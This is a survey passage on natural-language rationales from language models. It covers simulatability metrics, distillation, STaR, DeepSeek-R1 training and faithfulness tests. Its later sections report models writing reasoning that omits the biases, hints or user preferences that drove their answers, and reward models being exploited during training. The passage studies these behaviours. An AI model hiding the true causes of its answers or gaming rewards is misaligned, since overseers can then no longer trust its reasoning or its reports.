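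RORA also agreed better with human ratings. When crowd workers rated rationales from four language models on 229 questions, their ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with RORA and 0.05 with REV. Even RORA's score is therefore only weakly related to how people rate an individual rationale. Neither measure tests whether a rationale is true, so an invented fact that supports the answer could score well. REV can also give a high score to a persuasive rationale for a wrong answer, which its creators accept because they mean it to be read alongside accuracy.

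### Changing the question

All these measures test a rationale on the question it was written for, which is why leakage remains a problem. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) avoid it by measuring counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to different questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The explanation can state the original answer without giving away the answer to the new question.

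To measure it, they had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. People then inferred the model's answer to each from the explanation, or marked the question as one the explanation did not settle. Two scores follow:

precision = share of the settled questions on which people's inference matches the model's actual answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between the settled questions

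In one case, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, seldom eat pork. The facts are reasonable, and a reader would infer that pork belly is also hard to find there. But when asked about pork belly, GPT-4 answered that it is not hard to find.

On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Writing the reasoning before the answer made no clear difference. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.012), although the raters agreed moderately with one another (0.388). Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore do little to make its behaviour predictable.

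These figures lack a baseline, because people might have guessed many of the answers without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, supply one and express the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 80% to 86%, for example, is a normalized gain of 30%. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from real datasets. In one task, the models predicted heart disease from a patient's description, and each pair described two patients who differed in at most two features. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as simulators.

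Every model's explanations helped, with normalized gains from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 points of accuracy. The gains fell short of 100% partly because some models answer inconsistently. Qwen3-32B's gain was 35.6%, but even a simulator that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached only 77.8%. The average gain varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

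Mayne and colleagues then swapped each explanation for one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the Claude models, it went from 30.2% to 28.0%. So a model's own explanations do seem to contain some information about it that another model's explanations lack, but most of the benefit comes from information that any capable model could have provided.

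Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

The gains may not carry over to less structured settings. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested two Qwen models' explanations of their behaviour in transcripts, using five simulators of different strengths. The simulators did no better with the explanations than with the transcript alone. After training, the models' explanations helped the weak simulators and hurt the strong ones, because the explanations now contained confident, specific claims about what would change the models' behaviour, and these claims were often wrong. The results may differ from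 those of Mayne and colleagues because a table of patient features offers a short list of possible causes and a transcript does not.

### Written reasons against translated highlights

Simulatability only requires a prediction, so it can be used to compare a free-text rationale with a highlight. Hong and Roth (2026) made this comparison in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using three open models with seven or eight billion parameters that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. An attribution method altered parts of the passage to find which ones most affected the answer. A fixed template then stated the result in words, for example that the model mainly relied on a certain sentence. A judge, GPT-5-mini, predicted the model's exact answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added.

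| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution result, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

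A quoted sentence in a stiff template was several times as useful as a fluent rationale written after the answer. Fluency added nothing, and the rewritten attributions lost most of the benefit. Single words gave too little context to help.

The large gain from step-by-step reasoning should be interpreted cautiously. Llama's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers, so most of the gain evidently came from information about the passage. In the published examples, the reasoning also directly addresses the subject of the follow-up question, so the judge may sometimes have found the answer there, which would be another form of leakage.

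### Whether rationales help people

Most of these results come from using language models as simulators, and people may benefit less from rationales. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, had people answer questions with the help of machine-written rationales and found that the rationales were far from satisfactory as aids. Neither the accuracy of the model that wrote a rationale nor the rationale's similarity to a gold one reliably predicted whether it would help. A better predictor was whether the rationale helped people answer similar questions they had not yet seen, which is close to the idea behind counterfactual simulatability.

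*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared people and language models on the same kind of task. The 28 human participants saw GPT-4's answer to a StrategyQA question and predicted its answer to a variant of that question, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Participants made about 700 predictions in each round, so the gain in accuracy amounts to roughly 14 answers, which chance or a second look at the question could explain.

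Language-model judges gained far more in the main experiment, about 15 points for the stronger judge and 30 for the weaker. On the questions that people also answered, a judge's yes-or-no prediction matched the participants' only about 60% of the time. An automatic simulatability score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help a human reader.

The participants' notes suggest that people predicted GPT-4's answers well when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the new question, and less well when it contained a convincing but irrelevant detail. One participant first predicted GPT-4's answer correctly. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, the participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and changed to the wrong prediction.

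## Rationales written by large language models

The researchers only had to prompt GPT-4 to get the explanations those participants read. A few years earlier, they would first have needed a dataset of human-written rationales to train a model on. Since about 2021, large language models have been able to write a rationale for almost any question after seeing a few examples, and later without any. This solves the part of the scarcity problem that concerns inference, where a rationale is now always available. But the model may have the answer wrong, and usually nobody checks the rationale before someone relies on it.

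### Prompting with a few examples

Narang and colleagues had taught T5 to explain its answers with only 100 human rationales, but still trained it on all the labels. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) cut both labels and rationales to 48 examples per task. They used e-SNLI, the ECQA rationales for the correct option, and two other tasks, which were picking the more nonsensical of two sentences and deciding whether a post is offensive.

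They fine-tuned versions of T5 with up to three billion parameters on the 48 examples. They used GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. Its prompt contained 28 to 45 of the examples followed by the new question, and GPT-3 continued the pattern with an answer, the word "because" and a rationale. Raters then judged whether each rationale justified the answer. "Yes" counted as 100, "weak yes" as 67, "weak no" as 33 and "no" as 0. The table gives the average scores.

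| Task | T5, 3 billion parameters | GPT-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 41.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| ECQA | 34.2 | 45.1 | 70.9 |
| Nonsensical sentences | 33.4 | 42.2 | 77.2 |
| Offensive posts | 64.2 | 72.7 | 79.8 |
| Average | 43.4 | 50.6 | 76.3 |

The overall scores on the offensive-post data are high because half of the posts were harmless, and those all had the same sentence as their expected rationale. On the offensive posts alone, GPT-3 scored 52.6 and people scored 64.9. The raters also saw only questions that the model had answered correctly, so the scores don't cover its rationales for wrong answers.

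Larger models wrote better rationales. The three-billion-parameter models scored 14.8 points higher on average than the smallest ones, which had about 200 million parameters. But the more accurate model did not always write the more plausible rationales. The three-billion-parameter model correctly picked the nonsensical sentence 89.0% of the time and GPT-3 74.0%, yet raters found GPT-3's rationales more convincing.

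The examples in the prompt mattered a great deal. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) prompted GPT-3 first with crowd workers' rationales and then with 115 that they had carefully written themselves, using 8 to 24 in each prompt. They also gave GPT-3 the correct answer to each new question, because raters tend to mark down a rationale for an answer they disagree with. The crowd workers had been given the correct answers too.

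Raters compared GPT-3's rationale with the crowd worker's for 250 questions from each dataset. Each cell shows the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred GPT-3's rationale, then the percentage in which they preferred the worker's. The rest were ties.

| How GPT-3 produced the rationale | CoS-E | ECQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with crowd workers' rationales | 44.8 / 20.3 | 34.4 / 52.7 | 24.8 / 63.6 |
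| Prompt with the researchers' rationales | 78.9 / 7.2 | 45.7 / 44.5 | 40.7 / 49.6 |
| The same prompt, with a filter choosing from five rationales | 93.5 / 2.9 | 70.1 / 19.9 | 43.2 / 49.9 |

When prompted with examples from CoS-E, GPT-3 reproduced the sentence about rivers and valleys, including its misspelling. Its rationales were about as good as those in ECQA when the prompt contained better examples.

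### Judging rationales instead of writing them

For the filter in the last row, GPT-3 wrote five rationales for each question, the first by always taking the most probable next word and the other four by random sampling. Raters only had to mark each one as acceptable or not, which is quicker and cheaper than writing rationales. All three raters accepted the first rationale for 46.3% of the commonsense questions and at least one of the five for 79.5%. For natural language inference, the shares were 31.5% and 51.2%.

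Wiegreffe and colleagues then trained a three-billion-parameter model on these judgements to choose the best of the five rationales. On new commonsense questions, its choice satisfied all three raters 59.9% of the time. The rationale to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability did so 52.0% of the time, and a perfect filter would have reached 82.0%.

A filter of this kind selects rationales that people approve of, which are not always true or informative. Of the qualities that raters scored separately, grammar correlated most strongly with acceptability (0.31) and new information most weakly (0.05). When the filter selected a rationale other than the most probable one for a commonsense question, that rationale tended to add more information and support the answer better, but it scored lower for factual accuracy.

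These comparisons used GPT-3, a much weaker model than those of 2026, so they are better read as a lower bound on what prompting can produce. The result also depends on the quality of the human rationales. GPT-3's rationales beat crowd workers' hasty ones without filtering, clearly beat the more careful ones in ECQA only after filtering, and did not beat those in e-SNLI.

### Reasoning before the answer

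In both studies, GPT-3 wrote its rationale after the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reversed the order. Each example in the prompt had a question, then reasoning steps, then the answer. One test question was how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the examples had no reasoning steps, the model answered 27. When they did, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

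Almost all the mathematics datasets used the same eight hand-written examples. These examples more than doubled accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, for the largest GPT-3 model and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. The gain on CommonsenseQA was minimal. The method helped only models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and were less accurate than when they answered directly.

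To find out why the steps helped, Wei and colleagues tried three variations on GSM8K. In the first, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation but no content. In the second, it wrote only an equation, and in the third, it wrote the full reasoning after the answer. Accuracy with the dots or the late reasoning was about the same as with no reasoning, and the equation did not help much. The benefit therefore came from the written steps, which had to come before the answer, as one would expect of a model that generates text from left to right.

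They also read the reasoning behind 50 correct answers from LaMDA, another Google model. The reasoning was sound in 48 cases, and in the other two the model reached the right number by coincidence. Of 50 wrong answers, 46% came from reasoning that was nearly right but contained a small mistake, such as a calculation error or a missing step. The rest came from serious misunderstandings.

On such problems, a correct answer is good evidence of correct reasoning, because faulty calculations rarely produce the right number. This gave researchers an easy way to check generated rationales. If a dataset includes answers, a program can discard every rationale that leads to a wrong one.

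### Teaching a small model with a large model's rationales

Because a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is expensive to run, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (*Distilling Step-by-Step!*, 2023) used one only to help train a small model. They prompted PaLM with about ten examples per task and collected the rationales it wrote for the training questions. For a problem about how much more carpet a room needs, for instance, a rationale could state that area is length times width, which a small model might otherwise need many examples to learn.

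They then trained T5 on two separate tasks. One prefix on the input told T5 to produce the label, and another told it to produce the rationale. Training minimized

loss = label loss + λ × rationale loss

At inference, the user adds only the label prefix, and T5 answers without writing a rationale. This works because T5 learned to produce the label and the rationale separately, each from the question alone, so the rationales affect its answers only through the parameters the two tasks share.

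The table shows the percentage of correct answers from T5-Base. ANLI is a harder inference dataset than e-SNLI, and SVAMP consists of arithmetic problems.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| PaLM's rationale and the label as one text | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Two tasks, rationales from GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 89.12 | 48.15 | 63.25 | 63.00 |
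| Two tasks, rationales from PaLM (540 billion parameters) | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

The gain was six points on ANLI but only about one on e-SNLI and CommonsenseQA. The savings in data were larger. A model trained with rationales on an eighth of the e-SNLI training set beat one trained on all of its labels. On ANLI, a T5 with 770 million parameters trained on 80% of the data outperformed PaLM itself.

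Hsieh and colleagues lost most of the benefit of training on PaLM's rationales when they joined the rationale and the label into one text. This fits earlier results on CoS-E v1.0, where accuracy fell only when the model wrote both as one string. But Hase and colleagues, who used human rationales, gained almost nothing from separate outputs alone. Hsieh and colleagues' gains may therefore depend on PaLM's rationales as well as on separating the two tasks, but they did not compare human and model-written rationales under the same training.

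### Rationales in training and rationales at inference

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, explain that training a model on the label and rationale together can do harm because the rationale has many more tokens and so dominates the loss. Camburu and colleagues had corrected a similar imbalance with a weight. Shi and Bian's new method, Align, averages the label's loss and the rationale's loss separately and then adds them.

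They tested this on Chinese-language tasks such as reading comprehension, topic classification and detecting a writer's stance. Another model, Hunyuan-turbo, wrote about 250,000 rationales for the full collection of 34 datasets. Each model could train on rationales and still answer without writing one, so the study separates the effect of training on rationales from the effect of writing one when answering. Earlier experiments had often mixed the two. The table gives average scores over five tasks for three sizes of Qwen1.5, an open model.

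| Training | Output at inference | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Answer | 73.39 | 88.51 | 91.38 |
| Rationale and answer as one text | Rationale, then answer | 61.25 | 80.02 | 87.03 |
| Answer and rationale as one text | Answer | 68.09 | 84.42 | 89.88 |
| Separate examples, one shared average | Answer | 70.47 | 86.98 | 90.99 |
| Separate losses (Align) | Answer | 77.03 | 88.81 | 91.78 |
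| Separate losses (Align) | Rationale, then answer | 65.50 | 81.81 | 88.08 |

Only Align beat training on labels alone at every model size, and its gain was less than half a point for the two larger models. The last two rows compare the same trained models with and without a written rationale. Writing the rationale first lowered the smallest model's score by 11.53 points and the largest model's by 3.70.

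For Qwen models without this extra training, writing the rationale first made almost no difference at the smallest size and added 1.84 points at the largest. Shi and colleagues examined cases where the seven-billion-parameter Align model was right when it answered directly but wrong when it reasoned first. Most of the errors were misreadings of the text, not faulty logic. These tasks usually depend on one or two key phrases, and a rationale that covers the whole passage gives the model more chances to misread something.

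Another possible cause is that Hunyuan-turbo was given the correct label when it wrote the training rationales. Human raters had found its rationales clearly better with the label than without it, but a model trained on them must write its own without the label. The same mismatch damaged reasoning models trained on solutions that were written with the answer available. It matters less for a model that answers directly, because that model never has to write a rationale.

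Training on rationales helped more on tasks that were not in the training data. On an unfamiliar linguistics task, the smallest model scored 41.1 after Align training and 26.9 after training on labels alone. On stance detection, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 89.4 with rationales and 87.0 without them, while a 72-billion-parameter model that had not received this training scored 89.2.

### Rewarding better rationales

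A model trained this way can at best imitate its teacher's rationales, including the poor ones. Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, added a second stage to improve them. In the first, GPT-3 wrote five rationales for each training question, and the researchers kept those that led to the correct answer. They trained T5-Large, with about 0.7 billion parameters, to write a rationale and then an answer. In the second stage, programs scored T5's own outputs on four qualities:

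1. Plausibility: how likely the rationale is to make sense, as estimated by a larger model trained to check everyday statements.
2. Consistency: P(correct answer | question, rationale) − P(correct answer | question), computed with two other models.
3. Diversity: how little the rationale repeats its own phrases.
4. Correctness: 1 if T5's answer is right, and 0 otherwise.

The training procedure grouped the outputs by score and labeled each output with a marker for its group. T5 learned what kind of text went with each marker, and at inference it received the markers for the highest scores.

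Accuracy rose from 57.64% to 65.07% on StrategyQA and from 46.23% to 55.28% on NumerSense, a set of questions about everyday numbers. Across five datasets, most raters preferred only the new rationale for 67% to 83% of questions. But the plausibility score on StrategyQA rose only from 0.33 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ramnath and colleagues left out factual accuracy and completeness because they found no reliable automatic measure of either. A rationale can also increase the consistency reward by stating the answer, which is a weakness of the plain accuracy gain too.

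Distillation also provides rationales for tasks that have no human-written ones. One such task is deciding whether the same person wrote two documents, which people find very hard to do, let alone explain. For *CAVE* (Ramnath, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo compared pairs of texts on eight features, such as punctuation and tone. For each feature it wrote a short reason and a verdict of yes, no or maybe, and then gave an overall answer. The researchers discarded outputs in which the verdicts did not fit the overall answer, and trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the rest.

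By the same automatic test, at least 99% of the trained model's outputs were consistent. Three annotators who checked 150 of its rationales found more problems. All three agreed that the details in a reason matched the documents in only 77.8% of cases. Punctuation was the worst feature, with 63 of 150, even though it is easy to check whether a text contains parentheses. The filter compared parts of the rationale with one another but not with the documents, so it could not remove invented details.

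### Bootstrapping from answers

Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model learn from its own rationales instead. They started with GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, ten examples with rationales, and a large set of questions with answers only. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, repeats these steps:

1. The model reads the ten examples and a training question, and writes a rationale and an answer.
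2. If the answer is correct, the rationale goes into a new training set.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model sees the question again with the correct answer marked, and writes a rationale for that answer.
4. If the new rationale ends in the correct answer, it also goes into the training set, but without the mark.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the new training set and return to step 1 with the result, until accuracy stops rising.

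Without step 3, the model would learn only from questions it can already answer, and it would stop improving. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct. The model's rationale is that the answer should be a place that holds groceries before checkout. The training set omits the mark, as if the model had worked out the answer unaided.

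In step 3, the model is given the answer and writes a reason for it, as crowd workers did for e-SNLI and CoS-E. This is usually easier than finding the answer, but the person or model writing the reason may not have been able to use it to reach the answer.

The table shows accuracy on the development set of the five-choice CommonsenseQA.

| GPT-J | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompt with examples, answer only | 20.9 |
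| Prompt with examples, rationale first | 36.6 |
| Fine-tuned on all the answers | 60.0 |
| STaR without steps 3 and 4 | 68.8 |
| STaR | 72.5 |

A version of GPT-3 about 30 times as large, fine-tuned on the answers, scored 73.0%. STaR gained 12.5 points over fine-tuning the smaller model on answers, whereas most experiments with human rationales on these questions had found no gain or a loss. Unlike most models in those experiments, the STaR model writes its rationale before its answer, so it can use the rationale to choose the answer. It also learns from rationales it wrote itself, each of which has already led to the correct answer at least once.

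The marked answers contributed 3.7 of those points. Later studies found that reasoning written with the answer in view makes poor training data, but STaR uses such rationales only for questions the model would otherwise miss. They covered 8.5% of the training questions in the final round, compared with 78.2% for unaided rationales. On GSM8K they covered 0.5% and raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%, while fine-tuning on answers gave 5.8%.

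### Right answers for wrong reasons

STaR checks only the final answer, so a bad rationale stays in the training set whenever its answer is right. How often this happens depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest. With five choices, it guesses right on another 12% of the questions, so about 23% of the rationales that pass the check have nothing to do with the answer. With yes-or-no questions, about 43% do not. Zelikman and colleagues call filtering out bad reasoning in such settings an open problem.

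Several kinds of faulty rationale accompanied correct answers. Some only restated the question, for example by saying that learning about science would increase knowledge. Others were true but irrelevant. When asked what a small dog would bark up after a squirrel ran home, the model wrote, "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree."

In some experiments the model also trained on examples with the answer still marked, and it learned that the marked choice was always right. It could then give that choice even when its rationale supported another. When asked where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, the model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, but then answered "train station", the marked choice.

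Generating more attempts with more randomness produced more correct answers to train on but did not help. The model reached many of these answers through wrong reasoning, and on addition problems its written working gradually became meaningless.

Twenty crowd workers compared STaR's rationales with human ones from CoS-E and were 74% more likely to rank STaR's higher. Zelikman and colleagues take this as a sign that good rationales are hard to get from people, not that STaR's explanations are human-level. One of the human rationales was "BOB WILL NOT POKEMON CARDS WERE COMMON AND WORTHLESS". The workers also saw only questions that the model had answered correctly.

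Learning only from successes may also harm calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, because a training set without failures contains no examples of when to be unsure. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as its main baseline, describes STaR as often having this effect.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

STaR is close to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the corresponding gradient is the average of

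reward × ∇ log p(O, R | I)

over the model's attempts. This has the same form as the gradient that trained the word selector of Lei and colleagues, with a generated rationale in place of the selected words.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, applied the idea on a much larger scale. The first model it describes, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. It had no rationales to imitate, either from people or from another model. For each problem it made 16 attempts, and each earned a reward with two equal parts:

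reward = accuracy reward + format reward

The accuracy reward depends on whether the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests. The format reward requires the model to put its reasoning and its answer between the right tags. Neither reward depends on what the reasoning contains. DeepSeek chose not to have another neural network grade the reasoning, because models in large-scale training learn to exploit such graders' weaknesses.

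The training compares the attempts at one problem with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and four are correct. Counting only the accuracy reward, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable, while limiting how much the model can change in one update. STaR discards wrong attempts, so they don't contribute to its training. If all 16 attempts are wrong, however, they get the same reward and the model can't learn from them. The same problem led Zelikman and colleagues to show their model the answer.

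The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when the most common of several generated answers was used. Its reasoning grew much longer, to hundreds or thousands of tokens per problem. The model began to check its own steps and try alternatives, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its reasoning.

These rationales have no gold version to compare them with. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a rationale with a wrong step still earns full reward if the answer is correct. This happens less often on long problems with exact answers than on five-choice questions, but the reward is the same when it does. The reward also gives the model no reason to write for a reader. Whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer is a separate question.

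### Where human-written rationales remain

The reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore collected thousands of examples of a conversational, "human-aligned" thinking process and trained the model on them before reinforcement learning. It also added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text.

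The next stage resembled STaR. The model generated many solutions, and the developers selected the best and fine-tuned the model on them. With material for other tasks, such as writing, the training set had about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The few thousand initial examples thus mainly set the style of the reasoning, and the model produced most of the later reasoning examples itself.

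Many requests, such as writing an essay, have no answer that a program can check. For these, DeepSeek used reward models trained to predict which response is better. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary shown to the user, while the safety model scored the reasoning as well. Longer training on these preference-based rewards led the model to exploit them, so DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that training stage.

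Human-written rationales are also still used in prompts, often only about ten per task. The researchers usually wrote or edited these themselves. GPT-3 improved with the 115 carefully written rationales, which suggests that the effort was worthwhile, although Wei and colleagues found that examples written by three different people, in different styles, all worked clearly better than prompts without reasoning.

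## Whether the rationale explains the prediction

Examples written by people can teach a model what a good reason looks like, but not how the model itself reached an answer. Narang and colleagues conceded that WT5 could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation" instead of describing what had led to its prediction (quoted by Wiegreffe and colleagues).

Narang and colleagues also pointed out that we rely on people to explain their judgements even though they can't fully observe their own decision-making. That comparison is only partly reassuring. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated.

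### Why imitation gives no guarantee

WT5 is trained to reproduce the explanation that an annotator wrote for the correct label. No term in the loss depends on how the model computed its own label, so a model with faithful rationales and one with unfaithful rationales can reach the same loss. Training provides even less guidance for explaining wrong answers, because it includes only explanations of correct ones. The reward that reasoning models receive for correct final answers doesn't measure faithfulness either.

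A rationale may be faithful, but researchers have to test whether it is. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), the main difficulty is that nobody has a true explanation to compare the rationale with. Large models are also hard to examine from the inside, especially when a company keeps them private. In most tests, researchers therefore change something, such as the input or the reasoning, and observe what happens to the output.

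### Testing for a link between answer and rationale

T5-Base is large enough to learn to predict answers and write rationales as two separate skills. If it did, some disturbance should damage one skill and leave the other intact. Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for such cases in the self-rationalizing models they had trained on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E.

One test adds random noise to the numbers that represent each input word and increases the noise's variance step by step. At each level, it counts how many answers changed and measures how much the rationales improve a separate reading model's accuracy. The table shows the results for the hamburger question.

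| Noise variance | Answer | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | have fun | "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do" |
| 10 | have fun | "eating a hamburger with friends is fun" |
| 20 | a garbled piece of the question | "a hamburger is a hamburger" |
| 30 | "a indigestion", over and over | none |

The results were much the same across the whole dataset. On CoS-E v1.0, accuracy fell most steeply between variances of 15 and 20, and the rationales were least useful at 20. Answers and rationales also deteriorated together on e-SNLI and CoS-E v1.11.

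The other test asked whether both outputs depend on the same input words. Wiegreffe and colleagues estimated each word's importance from gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in the word would change the model's output:

importance of word i = Σₖ ‖∂sₖ / ∂xᵢ‖₁

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the word, and sₖ is the model's score for the k-th output token. Summing over the tokens of either the answer or the rationale gives the words that mattered for that part of the output.

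They then hid the most important 10%, 20% or 30% of the words, retrained the model and compared the results with those from hiding random words. On all three datasets, hiding the words that mattered for the rationale lowered the accuracy of the answers more than hiding random words did, and hiding the words that mattered for the answer likewise made the rationales worse.

Wiegreffe and colleagues call these conditions necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model can meet them even if its rationales do not explain its answers. The answer and the rationale depend on the same reading of the input, so strong noise could ruin both even if the model produced them by unrelated methods. The rationale also comes after the answer, so a garbled answer may itself disrupt the rationale. The word "friends" is important to almost anything a model could sensibly write about the hamburger question,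 whether or not the rationale explains the model's choice.

### Edited inputs and biased prompts

A more direct test changes the cause of an answer and checks whether the rationale mentions the change. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words into inputs until a model changed its answer. If adding "sick" before "friends" changes the answer to the hamburger question from "have fun" to "indigestion", the test counts a rationale that doesn't mention "sick" as unfaithful.

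The test is simple to run, but a rationale that repeats the whole input would always pass. Mayne and colleagues add that random insertions can be irrelevant or can produce text unlike the model's usual input, so its response to them may reveal little about how it normally behaves.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased the prompts they gave to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the correct choice in every example in the prompt was (A), which made the models more likely to choose (A) for the new question. Accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 points. The models wrote reasoning that supported the wrong answers but almost never mentioned the pattern.

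In these cases the reasoning came before the answer, so generating the reasoning first doesn't guarantee that it is faithful. The bias can influence the reasoning, which then leads step by step to the answer the bias favoured. A reader who checks the argument may find that it is weak but won't be able to tell that the bias caused the weakness.

### Interrupted reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) changed the model's reasoning while keeping the question the same. They either cut the reasoning off partway and made the model answer immediately, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same however much of the reasoning is missing, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach it.

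The results depended strongly on the task. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three of eight multiple-choice tasks, but more than 60% of the time on the algebra word problems that Ling and colleagues released in 2017. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that tests of this kind found signs of unfaithfulness especially in larger models. One likely reason is that a larger model can answer more questions without writing out its reasoning.

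This test measures whether the model needs the text. A person who knows a proof by heart doesn't need to write it out, but the written version can still accurately explain why they believe the theorem. An unchanged answer therefore does not show whether the reasoning describes what happened inside the model. A changed answer is better evidence because it shows that the text affected the result.

### Hints and preferences in reasoning models

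Reasoning models write far more before they answer, which gives them more room to mention what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models do so by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. They then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint in cases where it had changed the model's answer.

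Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites the finding that the share was below 20% for many kinds of hint. It also cites evidence that reasoning models are more faithful than comparable models not trained to reason, though far from perfect.

Those models date from early 2025. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on 15 newer open-weight models from eight families, with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. The scenarios concern contested issues, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt contained a cue about which side the user preferred.

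The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as when an agent looks through someone's email. It was either a summary that stated the preference or raw material, such as messages or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. The cue was worded identically in both places, so its wording can't explain a difference between them.

Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than earlier tests. Reasoning that mentions the preference once doesn't pass unless it also states a decision to tailor the answer to it. They combined two rates:

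unverbalized adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

For example, if half of a model's answers follow the cue and the decision to follow it appears in the reasoning for 60% of those answers, the rate of unverbalized adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

All 15 models stated the decision more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it came through a tool, by margins ranging from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Unverbalized adoption was 3 to 21 points higher for cues that came through a tool. The models also stated the decision more often for summaries than for raw material.

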